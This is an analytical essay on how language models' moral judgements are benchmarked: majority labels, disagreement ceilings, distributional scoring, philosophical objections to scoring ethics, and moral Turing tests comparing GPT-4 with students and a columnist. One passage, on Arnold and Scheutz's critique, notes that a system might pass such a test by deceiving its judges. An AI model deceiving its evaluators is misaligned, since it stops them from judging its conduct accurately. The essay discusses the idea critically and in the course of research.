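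In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended Takemoto's earlier road-accident experiment, which Oh and Demberg also repeated, to many more language models. They tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 accidents each and estimated how much each of nine attributes changed a group's chance of being spared. They then measured the distance between each model's nine estimates and those of the human players, where zero is a perfect match.

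The players' figure for age is 0.5, which means that being young instead of elderly raised the chance of being spared by about 50 percentage points. The figures for high social status and physical fitness are 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a model matches the players on the other six attributes but gives no weight to age, status or fitness. Its distance from the players is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.62. A model that matches them on all nine attributes, including their preference for saving fit and high-status people, has a distance of zero, but many people would consider the first model more ethical.

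Bin Ahmad and Takemoto usually call their measure alignment with human preferences, which is accurate. But when they consider whether larger models are worth the extra computation, they describe a trade-off with "judgment quality", which treats closeness to the players' preferences as a measure of how good the judgements are.

People's votes in a game may not express their moral views. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with votes from a humorous web game about runaway trolleys. In one round, players can save five people by diverting the trolley towards themselves, and only 38 per cent of 13.8 million votes were for doing so. All the models in the comparison chose to divert it, so they are all wrong if the majority vote is taken as the correct answer. But players voted on what they would do, not on what would be right, and someone who wouldn't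 give up her own life may still admire a person who would.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even if a test is meant only to measure agreement with people, disagreement among them limits how high a model can be expected to score. Suppose that 70 per cent of people favour one answer to each item, and that a model always gives the majority answer. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, the model's expected accuracy is 70 per cent. A model could be expected to score higher only if it had information about the particular annotators.

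The ceiling is higher if each label is the majority verdict of five annotators. The majority favours the more popular answer if three, four or all five of them do:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the model's expected accuracy is about 84 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other panel sizes. Its last column gives the expected accuracy of an ordinary person from outside the panel who answers the same items.

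| Annotators per item | Model that always gives the popular answer | Ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% |

The ceiling approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows only because a larger panel's majority is easier to predict. Three people in ten still disagree with the label on every item. The model scores higher than the ordinary person in every row because it always gives the majority view, while a person sometimes disagrees with it. A model said to have surpassed human accuracy on moral questions may therefore only be more conventional than most people.

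Scores above the ceiling are suspicious. If a model scored 95 per cent on a large test of this sort with five annotators per item, it would most likely have been exposed to the labels.

On a real test, the level of agreement varies between items, and researchers can only estimate it. In one *Scruples* anecdote, someone shut the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson. If only 80 per cent of the community held this view, seven commenters would still be unanimous about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). Treating the observed shares as the community's true shares would therefore overestimate the best possible accuracy. *Scruples* introduces a statistical method that corrects for this using the pattern of votes across the whole dataset. In simulations, its estimate of the best possible accuracy was off by about 1 per cent, even with only three annotators per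 item.

### Scoring against the whole distribution

A majority label is the same whether people split 51 to 49 or agree unanimously. Researchers can instead use the full distribution of human answers as the ground truth and score a model by how closely its own distribution of answers matches it. Suppose 70 per cent of people find an action acceptable, and a researcher asks two models about it 100 times each. Model A answers "acceptable" every time, so the gap between its answers and people's is 0.30. Model B answers "acceptable" 65 times, so its gap is 0.05. If the researcher compared only each model's most frequent answer with the majority label, both models would get the same score.

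*Scruples* recommends measures of this kind, including *cross-entropy*, which depends on the probability that a model gives to the answers people chose. Lower is better, but the best possible score isn't zero when people disagree. If people split 70 to 30, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 70 per cent scores 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 50 per cent scores 0.69, and an overconfident model that gives it 90 per cent does worse still, at 0.76.

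Russo and colleagues used the simpler gap. Their 1,618 dilemmas come with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each, and they asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Among single models, GPT models had the smallest average gap, at 0.25, followed by Claude models at 0.28. A panel that mixed answers from several models did best, at 0.22. Models told to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did no better than the ordinary GPT models.

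Models matched people well where at least 90 per cent of commenters agreed, but the gap between them grew as agreement fell. On dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. A gap of 0.34 on an even split means that a model gives one answer 84 per cent of the time. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

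Part of the pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95 per cent of people agree and 0.50 where they split evenly, so any model that tends to stick to one answer will look worse as consensus falls. Chance also contributes, because with 32 answers on each side, even a model whose true tendency was exactly 50 to 50 would show an average gap of about 0.10. The measured gap is well above that, so the finding stands, but it doesn't show that models understand difficult cases less well. On evenly divided cases, a model that considered the dilemma carefully and reached the same conclusion every time would get a large gap, while one that answered at random would do very well.

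Distributional scoring represents what people think more accurately than a majority label does, but it still measures only how closely a model's answers match people's answers. If 40 per cent of a population were prejudiced, a model would have to give the prejudiced answer 40 per cent of the time to get a perfect score.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Researchers who want a single label per item have to combine people's judgements, and the method they use can change the answer. Snoswell and colleagues draw on 2002 work by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose three annotators consider whether the woman wronged her friend by going to look after her sister's children. All three accept the rule that an act is wrong if, and only if, it broke a promise and there was no excuse.

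| | She broke a promise | She had no excuse | She acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Annotator 2 thinks the flu excused her. Annotator 3 thinks it didn't, but also thinks she had only said she would try to help, which isn't a promise. Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities hold that she broke a promise, that she had no excuse and that she did nothing wrong. Together, these views contradict the rule that all three annotators accept.

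If all three questions were test items with majority labels, a model could get every item right only by contradicting itself, and a model that followed the rule could score at most 67 per cent. The researcher could instead take votes on the first two questions and deduce the third label from the results. That label would be "yes", although two of the three annotators believe the woman did nothing wrong. List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure that treats all annotators alike and all propositions alike can produce a complete and consistent set of labels for every combination of consistent individual views.

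Snoswell and colleagues say that such inconsistency is highly probable, which may be too strong for a single case. If three annotators each picked at random from the four possible combinations of answers to the first two questions, the majorities would clash in 6 of 64 equally likely outcomes, or about 9 per cent. Over ten such unrelated cases, the chance of at least one clash is about 63 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real annotators don't answer at random. A dataset containing only final verdicts can't reveal the problem, because it has no record of what the annotators thought about the promise or the excuse.

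## Does an accuracy score presuppose moral facts?

A crowd, a panel of experts or a legal document can supply the labels for a moral test, but none can guarantee that the labels are morally right. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this makes it impossible to benchmark ethics, whether by scoring one model or comparing two. In a 2022 draft of their paper, they describe the question of how ethical a model's decisions are as incoherent. In the revised version, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2025, they call it question-begging at best and incoherent at worst, but they still conclude that no benchmark could answer it.

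### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth, so a benchmark of ethics needs answers that are in fact morally correct.
2. There are such answers only if moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes.
3. Researchers would also need a way of finding out which claims those are.
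4. Philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true, so researchers aren't entitled to assume it.
5. If moral realism is false, there is nothing to compare the model's answers with.

"Ground truth" here means something stricter than the answers a test treats as correct, which can come from a survey. In *A Category Mistake* (2022), a post for the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), LaCroix describes how relying on a survey narrows the question. Researchers want to know which decision is ethically correct, but they ask what the majority prefers instead. Since the sample is probably unrepresentative, and people's stated preferences may not be their real ones, the data show only what most respondents to one survey say they prefer.

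Even if all five steps are right, they show only that benchmarking ethics is impossible if moral realism is false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side on whether realism is true, so they need another argument for the case in which it is. They offer one about rare situations that no dataset can fully cover. If both arguments worked, benchmarking ethics would be impossible whether or not realism is true.

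### What "correct" means on four views

The table applies moral realism and three rival views to the claim that it would be wrong to leave two small children alone for the day to help a friend move house.

| View | What someone does by making the claim | What "the correct option" can mean | What accuracy could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | States a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | The option that is in fact right | How often the model is right, if the labels are |
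| Relativism | States what some moral code forbids | The option that this code requires | How well the model follows the code |
| Non-cognitivism | Expresses disapproval, without stating anything true or false | The option that the labellers approve of | How well the model matches their attitudes |
| Error theory | Tries to state a moral fact, and fails because there are none | Nothing, except within a convention or a useful fiction | How well the model follows the convention |

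According to error theory, every claim that something is wrong is false. If so, on a test that offers only "wrong" and "not wrong", "not wrong" is literally the correct answer to every item, and a model that always gave it should score 100 per cent. An error theorist could avoid this result by reading "not wrong" as "morally permissible", but that is also a moral claim and therefore false, so no answer could be correct.

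Moral realism doesn't guarantee a meaningful score either. Suppose there are moral facts, and a tenth of the labels in a two-option test get them wrong. A model that always gave the morally right answer would score 90 per cent, while a model that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100. Image datasets have a milder form of this problem. LaCroix's post for the Blog of the APA cites a finding that nearly 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet are incorrect. Researchers can usually settle what a picture shows by looking at it again, but they may repeat the original mistake when they re-examine a moral case.

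### Does "correct" require moral realism?

Disagreement among philosophers shows that moral realism needs a defence, not that it is false. Philosophers also disagree about whether science gives us knowledge of things that nobody can observe, yet physicists still measure the mass of the electron. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably answer that a company that calls its product ethical asks for a kind of trust that physicists don't, and so owes its customers a defence of moral realism. That seems fair. But the lack of a defence would make benchmarking impossible only if nobody could ever give one. LaCroix describes the conclusion of his post as more modest than that of the joint paper. He argues in the post that attempts to benchmark ethics with moral dilemmas currently fail because researchers aren't measuring what they think they are.

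It is also hard to avoid making moral judgements while philosophers debate whether there are moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni call it morally dubious to have models predict who survived the *Titanic*, a popular exercise in which the best predictors are gender and the fare a passenger paid. They call some image-editing tasks, such as applying make-up to pictures of women, ethically problematic because the tasks reinforce sexism. They make these judgements without first establishing moral realism, and nobody would expect them to establish it. If they can judge those tasks wrong by giving reasons, a researcher can presumably label a test item in the same way. They could reply that readers can dispute a reason, whereas a score of 82 per cent looks like a measurement and hides the judgements behind it. This is a good objection to publishing scores without the reasons for the labels, but a researcher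 could answer it by publishing those reasons.

Some philosophers also deny that correct moral answers require moral realism. Minimalists about truth hold that "it is true that cruelty is wrong" means no more than "cruelty is wrong", so anyone willing to assert the second can assert the first. Quasi-realists agree with non-cognitivists that moral judgements express attitudes, but they try to explain why we can still speak of moral truths and mistakes. The best-known quasi-realist is Simon Blackburn, whose view LaCroix and Luccioni mention only briefly, as the idea that we project a "network of attitudes" onto the world.

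A quasi-realist could record "wrong" as the correct label for leaving the children alone. She could add that it would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, so she isn't merely reporting a survey. Her labels and scores could be identical to a realist's. LaCroix and Luccioni would say that she has kept the word "correct" but given up what makes it matter, since on their account no alternative to realism implies that a benchmark measures agreement with an objective principle. She might accept that and ask what difference it makes to the test. She and the realist would both have to give reasons for a disputed label, because "it's a fact" won't persuade anyone who thinks otherwise. Justifying particular labels to those people is the harder practical problem, and neither theory solves it.

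The published version also addresses the objection that a moral test may not need moral facts. After all, a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses and zebras, and researchers can score it, although there are no unicorns. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the analogy is faulty because the pictures of unicorns are real and people largely agree about what counts as a unicorn. Without moral facts, they argue, researchers could at most have accurate data about preferences, values or conventions.

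Part of this reply works against the people making it, because if agreement makes data about unicorns accurate, it should also make data about moral cases accurate where people agree. The stronger part of the reply is that the moral data would still be about a convention. A convention is enough for unicorns, since an animal in a picture is a unicorn if it fits the conventional description. But most people don't think an act is wrong just because people call it wrong. If they did, they couldn't make sense of the idea that a whole society was once mistaken about slavery.

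### Saying whose standard it is

A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by reporting a score relative to a declared standard. For example, she can write that model A chose the option most of a five-person panel preferred in 82 per cent of 200 everyday dilemmas, instead of writing that model A is "82 per cent ethical". The claim about the panel could be true even if there were no moral facts.

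The standard could also be a moral theory, if the labels come from the kind of derivation that Kierans and colleagues describe. The scorer needs to know what the theory implies, which may be difficult, but she doesn't need to know whether it is true, so she can check the derivation even if she rejects the theory.

LaCroix and Luccioni would hardly object, because they recommend something similar. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, since anyone who talks about values has to say which values and whose. The 2022 draft contains a template for such claims, "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". For the 200 dilemmas, V would be the panel's majority verdicts and C would be everyday conflicts between obligations, which leaves disagreement only about what to call the result.

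The name matters because readers draw conclusions from it. An anti-realist might argue that, if there are no moral facts, survey data are the closest we can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix answers that this is true but beside the point, since researchers often believe, and tell others, that they are measuring moral facts. Some recent papers are more careful. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which adapts items from ETHICS, calls a match between a model's final judgement and a person's "label agreement". It treats accuracy as one layer of evidence and also compares the reasons that people and models give.

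*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) calls the labels in older benchmarks "putative" ground truth. But it credits models with "substantial moral knowledge" because they identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. Knowledge normally implies truth, and matching experts is not enough to show that a model's moral judgements are true.

Talking about values doesn't remove the moral question, however. The template "model M aligns with values V" could accurately describe a model that aligned perfectly with the values of a nineteenth-century slave owner. A hospital that reads such a statement still has to decide whether V are good values for a hospital. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge this, and complain that researchers concentrate on the technical problem of building values into models and neglect the question of which values are appropriate.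 Their proposal makes that question harder to overlook, but answering it requires the kind of ethical judgement that they say no benchmark can validate.

### Cases that nearly everyone agrees on

A test of clear cases needs weaker assumptions than a test of ethics in general. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that different moral theories often recommend the same action, though perhaps for different reasons. Leaving two small children alone for the day to carry a friend's boxes is wrong according to almost any theory, almost any society's code and almost anyone's attitudes. The label is therefore acceptable on three of the four views in the table. Only an error theorist has to call it false, though she would presumably still want a babysitter who agreed with it.

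Some benchmarks separate clear cases from unclear ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes one, MoralChoice, which draws on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality and has low- and high-ambiguity scenarios. A single accuracy figure makes much more sense for the low-ambiguity scenarios. LaCroix and Luccioni could still say that even wide agreement is a sociological fact, and that near-unanimity among annotators isn't near-unanimity among people. Both points are true, and they show that the labels could be wrong. But a reader who is confident that leaving the children alone is wrong has no reason to give up that judgement just because other people share it.

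The bigger drawback of clear cases is that they may be too easy for models. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that language models agree with common sense in unambiguous moral scenarios, which is consistent with some models' perfect scores on Moral Stories. Passing such a test is weak evidence of how a model handles difficult cases. Failing is more informative, because a model that gets clear cases wrong for reasons other than wording or format is probably unsafe to rely on for harder ones.

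In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan think that research on machine ethics has neglected this sort of basic competence. They argue that many people deciding whether to deploy a machine care less about difficult dilemmas than about whether a household robot will stop a child from falling down the stairs, or whether a healthcare system will put a patient's welfare before its designers' sponsorship deals. Researchers can test for this competence without first settling whether moral realism is true.

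### Do moral dilemmas have right answers?

LaCroix also objects that scoring a model's answer to a moral dilemma is a category mistake, because moral dilemmas "have no right answer by design". In the usual version of the trolley problem, diverting the tram kills one person and saves five. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the tram's path. Most people would divert the tram but not push the person, although the numbers are the same. Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion, because people have fewer fixed opinions about trams. According to LaCroix, philosophers compare such cases to find out what explains our intuitions, so the proper conclusion has the form "if your intuitions are like this, then X explains them", not "divert the tram".

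The claim that the cases have no right answers doesn't follow from their purpose. A chess position set up to illustrate a principle can still have a best move. LaCroix also rephrases the claim at one point, saying that a dilemma poses a problem that is "inherently difficult, by design", but many difficult problems have answers. And he concedes in a footnote that if utilitarianism turned out to be the correct theory, researchers could use dilemmas to check a model's decisions. In that case, the lack of an established moral theory is what prevents scoring, and the objection returns to the argument about moral facts.

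Some cases may really lack a right answer, though. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning twins, Anna and Ben, and nothing favours either. Some philosophers would call this a *genuine dilemma*, in which she does wrong whatever she does. They can point out that she would probably feel guilty about the twin she left, and that we would think less of her if she felt nothing. The main argument against this description is that the following five claims can't all be true:

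1. She ought to save Anna.
2. She ought to save Ben.
3. She can't save both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that she ought to save both twins. The fifth then implies that she can save both, which contradicts the third. Anyone who thinks that she does wrong whatever she does has to reject the fourth claim or the fifth. Others reject the first two and say that she ought to save one twin and may choose either. On that view, her guilt is understandable but mistaken. Neither option is best on either view, so a test that requires one name as the answer has no single correct label.

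If a tenth of the items in a two-option test were like this, and the designers labelled them arbitrarily, a morally perfect model would match about half of those labels and score about 95 per cent overall. Designers could fix this by adding "either" or "neither" as an answer, but they would first have to recognise which items need it.

It is difficult to identify cases that have no right answer, because cases can be controversial for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues define ethical dilemmas as cases in which the right course of action "is not clear even to humans". In one of their examples, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he breaks into the house of Carla, another diabetic, and takes some of hers. There may well be a right answer that is hard to know. In other cases, people are confident but still disagree because they weigh the same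 considerations differently. A vote could split evenly for any of these three reasons, so an even split can't show that a case has no right answer.

Benchmarks call all of these cases dilemmas, and most contain a mixture. The following classification is rough.

| Test items | Likely type | Can one label be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Short ETHICS scenarios and Moral Stories | Mostly clear, because of how the designers wrote or filtered them | Usually |
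| Conflicts from Reddit | Clear or disputed, with perhaps a few genuine dilemmas | Often, but some labels will be controversial |
| Road accidents that pit more lives against fewer | Disputed between moral theories | Only given a theory, or an argument for one answer |
| Road accidents that pit a man against a woman, all else equal | Plausibly no best option | Probably not |

For other datasets it is hard to tell. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, reports that about half the items in CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark based partly on a television programme about moral norms, are moral dilemma scenarios, but this doesn't establish how many lack a right answer. LaCroix's objection is sound for the last row of the table and possibly for some Reddit conflicts, but not for everything that benchmark designers call a dilemma. His criticism of the choice of cases is stronger. Philosophers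 often use trolley problems to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so a test that relies on them is likely to award points on the items whose labels are least secure.

### Rare situations

The remaining argument is meant to work even if moral realism is true. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a system in the real world could face an unlimited variety of situations, so no dataset can include them all. The rare ones form a "long tail", and some are dangerous. In LaCroix's example, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's software had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

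The example shows how serious such failures can be, but the car failed to recognise a pedestrian. It didn't face a moral dilemma or give a wrong moral verdict. The long tail affects tests of vision, medical diagnosis and translation as much as tests of ethics, and LaCroix and Luccioni call it a longstanding issue in AI. If it made benchmarking impossible, it would do so in all these fields, including image recognition, which they treat as a comparatively easy case. They reply that the stakes are higher in ethics, since a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game. But a missed tumour is also a high-stakes error, and nobody concludes that diagnostic accuracy is impossible to measure. The usual conclusion is that doctors need more evidence than one test score before they rely on the system.

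The argument does limit what anyone can infer from a score. If a certain kind of emergency makes up one in 10,000 of the decisions a model will face, a random sample of 200 decisions has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one, yet the model would face about 100 in a million decisions. Even for ordinary cases, 200 correct answers out of 200 are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 errors in a million decisions. Researchers can reduce the risk by deliberately writing test items about rare emergencies, but only those they can think of.

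## How do people judge which of two agents is more ethical?

When people compare two agents, their judgements replace the ground truth as the standard. The best-known proposal compares a machine with a person. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser began with the basic moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral discourse from a person's. However, a machine could fail by being too good, because a judge who reads ten unusually fair answers may rightly suspect that no ordinary person wrote them.

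Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative test. Judges say whether the machine or the person acted less morally, and the machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the person.

They had doubts about this version too. Like plain accuracy, a count of defeats gives each one equal weight, so a machine could pass even if one of its few defeats was for a grave act. A tester could fail any machine that does something grave even once, but somebody would then have to decide which acts are grave without relying on the comparison. They also questioned whether matching people is good enough, since we may want to hold machines to a higher standard. People sometimes lie to get out of helping a friend, but few hospitals would accept an advice system that lied as often as people do.

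A pass also means little if the test is small. If "more often" means a statistically significant difference, a machine judged less moral in 14 of 20 pairs would still pass, because the p-value is about 0.12.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing a moral evaluation on imitation. A system might pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving acceptable answers for bad reasons. They would prefer designers to build transparent, verifiable systems that explicitly represent the norms behind their decisions. Their objection to imitation matters less for the comparative form of the test, which rewards better conduct rather than more human conduct. Deception is a problem for both forms, because the judge sees only what the system produces. However, a language model is hard to verify in the way they propose, because it has no explicit list of norms to check.

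### GPT-4 against students and a newspaper columnist

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both forms on GPT-4. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They then asked GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answers. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

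The judges were 286 US adults, from a sample chosen to represent the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They read the two answers to each case side by side and answered ten questions about them by choosing one answer or "no preference". They didn't know that a computer had written half of the answers, and only seven guessed. The table gives the number of pairs in which the average judge preferred GPT-4, minus the number in which that judge preferred the student.

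| Question | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Which is more intelligent? | 2.96 |
| Which is more rational? | 2.40 |
| Which do you agree with more? | 2.10 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 1.54 |
| Which is more virtuous? | 1.17 |
| Which is fairer? | 1.12 |
| Which author is a better person? | 1.08 |
| Which is more compassionate? | None |

All the leads in the table are statistically significant. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (*r* = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently the judges favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much. If there were no ties, a lead of 1.17 would mean the average judge found GPT-4 more virtuous in about 5.6 pairs and the student more virtuous in 4.4. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but its lead on virtue was modest, and much smaller than its lead on intelligence.

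The team then told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80 per cent of the judges did so correctly more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test but passed the comparative one, a kind of result that the comparative test was meant to allow for.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a model with a more demanding standard than students, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, but the difference in nuance was not significant. In a separate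 study, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

The title of the 2024 preprint said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist in providing moral guidance. The published title says that it "rivals" one in "perceived" moral expertise, which is closer to what ratings can show. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with skepticism because the columnist's questions are so difficult.

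Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with the same columnist under tighter controls. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, so it was unlikely to have seen Appiah's replies. They also gave it one of his other replies to imitate, which made the two styles more alike. The 212 people who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7 per cent of the time, which is close to an even split. They were asked which advice was more *useful*, not which was more ethical.

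Their earlier pilot suggests that the format of the question affects people's judgements. Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time, out of seven, gave GPT-4 and Appiah almost the same marks, and the gap of 0.11 points could easily be chance. Those who saw both pieces side by side chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. A direct comparison may reveal a small preference that separate ratings miss, although the two groups contained different people and neither was large.

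### Six models, and cases with buried details

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked judges about parts of moral reasoning instead of overall virtue. In their first experiment, they took 12 cases from published datasets and collected answers from six models and from non-philosophers. Each answer listed the morally relevant features of the case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. For the human answers, the team chose the best of four to six for each case. They showed 590 judges pairs of answers and asked which was better on each of the five parts.

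Kilov and colleagues suspected that published cases make it easy for a model to identify the morally important details. If a story mentions little besides a theft and a sick child, there isn't much doubt about which details matter. For the second experiment, they started with 351 unpublished stories, used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language from a selection, and had a moral philosopher choose 12 in which the important features were mixed with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 judges.

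The team compared each system with the non-philosophers using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into strength scores. The table shows the estimated chance that a judge would prefer the system's answer to a non-philosopher's on the first question, about identifying the morally relevant features.

| System | Published cases | Cases with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
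| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No reliable difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the non-philosophers on any question. In the second, three models did significantly worse on this question, but no model differed reliably from the non-philosophers on giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The researchers were surprised that the philosophers had no significant advantage on any question. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday cases like these, or lay judges don't notice where it helps.

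Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard cases make models look better than they are. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than their cases. The second used new human answers, and because the non-philosophers are the baseline, better answers from them would make every model look worse. Most judges in the first experiment lived in North America, while most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. A better-controlled test would give the same judges two versions of each case, one with the irrelevant details and one without.

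The judges also disagreed often. On average, 72 per cent of those who compared the same two answers to a question chose the more popular one in the first experiment, and 73 per cent did in the second. Kilov and colleagues call this good consistency, but with about 8 to 12 judges per comparison, choosing at random would produce an average majority of roughly 61 to 64 per cent. The judges shared some standard, but probably not a very precise one.

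The models in all these experiments are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models compare with people. The results are still useful for working out what such judgements measure.

### "Judged more moral" and "more moral"

In the gunpoint case, the student and GPT-4 both said that the robbery was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Since the verdicts are the same, a judge who finds GPT-4 more virtuous must be responding to its reasons or its wording. Most judges preferred GPT-4's answer, but this is evidence that the answer was morally better only if judges can recognise moral quality and aren't mainly responding to something else.

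Even if judges preferred GPT-4's answers because its reasons were better, that wouldn't show that GPT-4 would act better. Allen, Varner and Zinser's comparative test was about conduct, but the judges in all these experiments read what agents wrote about other people's conduct or problems. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral offences from breaches of convention, so saying the right things about robbery is weak evidence of moral character.

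Differences in length and style could also explain why GPT-4's answers seemed morally superior. Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, and its answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. They also corrected grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", which GPT-4 used in almost every answer. These steps reduced the differences in style but did not eliminate them. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the apparent moral superiority to style.

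To check whether length affects judges' preferences, researchers can split the results by which reply was longer. In the earlier invented comparison of two models on 200 cases, judges preferred A's reply in 120 and B's in 60. Suppose A's reply was longer in 150 of the 200 cases.

| | A preferred | B preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reply longer (150 cases) | 105 | 33 | 12 |
| B's reply longer (50 cases) | 15 | 27 | 8 |
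| All cases | 120 | 60 | 20 |

Each model does better when its reply is the longer one. If the win rates in each row stayed the same but each model had written the longer reply in 100 cases, A would have won by only 100 to 76. This smaller lead isn't necessarily the true one, because controlling for length may also remove some of the moral quality that the judges were supposed to notice. For example, when the woman who promised to help her friend move house asks for advice, a reply that also suggests ringing the friend tonight is longer and arguably more ethical.

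The evidence on style is mixed. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people whether they agreed with moral judgements by humans and by two older GPT-3.5 models. Length and typing errors influenced whether people thought a machine had written a text, but not whether they agreed with it. When the researchers had one model's answers rewritten to be shorter and contain typos, people no longer leaned towards the machine on the most difficult dilemmas. However, their preference for that model's original answers had not been statistically significant.

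Fluency alone can't easily explain the results of Kilov and colleagues' experiments either. The models presumably wrote as smoothly about the new cases as about the published ones, yet several lost. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges, and suggest having a model rephrase the human answers or humans rephrase the models' answers. That would make the styles more similar, though the rewriting might also improve the reasoning.

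Knowing the source affects people's choices. When Meincke and colleagues labelled each piece of advice with its source, the share of choices that went to GPT-4 fell from 53.7 to 46.8 per cent, although the advice was unchanged. They assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the labels very probably caused the drop. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with judgements they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the participants guessed the source themselves, and some may have attributed a text to a machine because they disliked the text.

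### What a sound human comparison needs

Both agents have to face the same cases, or one may be judged more ethical because its cases were easier. This is simple to arrange when the agents give written advice. But when an agent acts over many steps, its actions change the situations it faces later, so researchers can give two such agents the same starting point but not the same later choices.

Researchers should hide the agents' identities, because a judge who recognises a model may vote for or against its maker. Removing the names may not be enough. Aharoni's judges rarely suspected a machine until someone mentioned one, but then they could usually identify it. Researchers should also remove phrases that reveal an agent's identity, and ask judges afterwards who they think wrote the answers.

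Swapping the order matters because some judges favour a position. If A and B are equally good but one judge in five always picks the first answer, A will get 60 per cent of the votes when it always comes first. Kilov and colleagues excluded 13 people across their two experiments for always choosing the same position. They also reversed the order of each pair of systems between odd-numbered and even-numbered cases. This balances the overall result, but to interpret a result on a single case, researchers would need to show that case in both orders.

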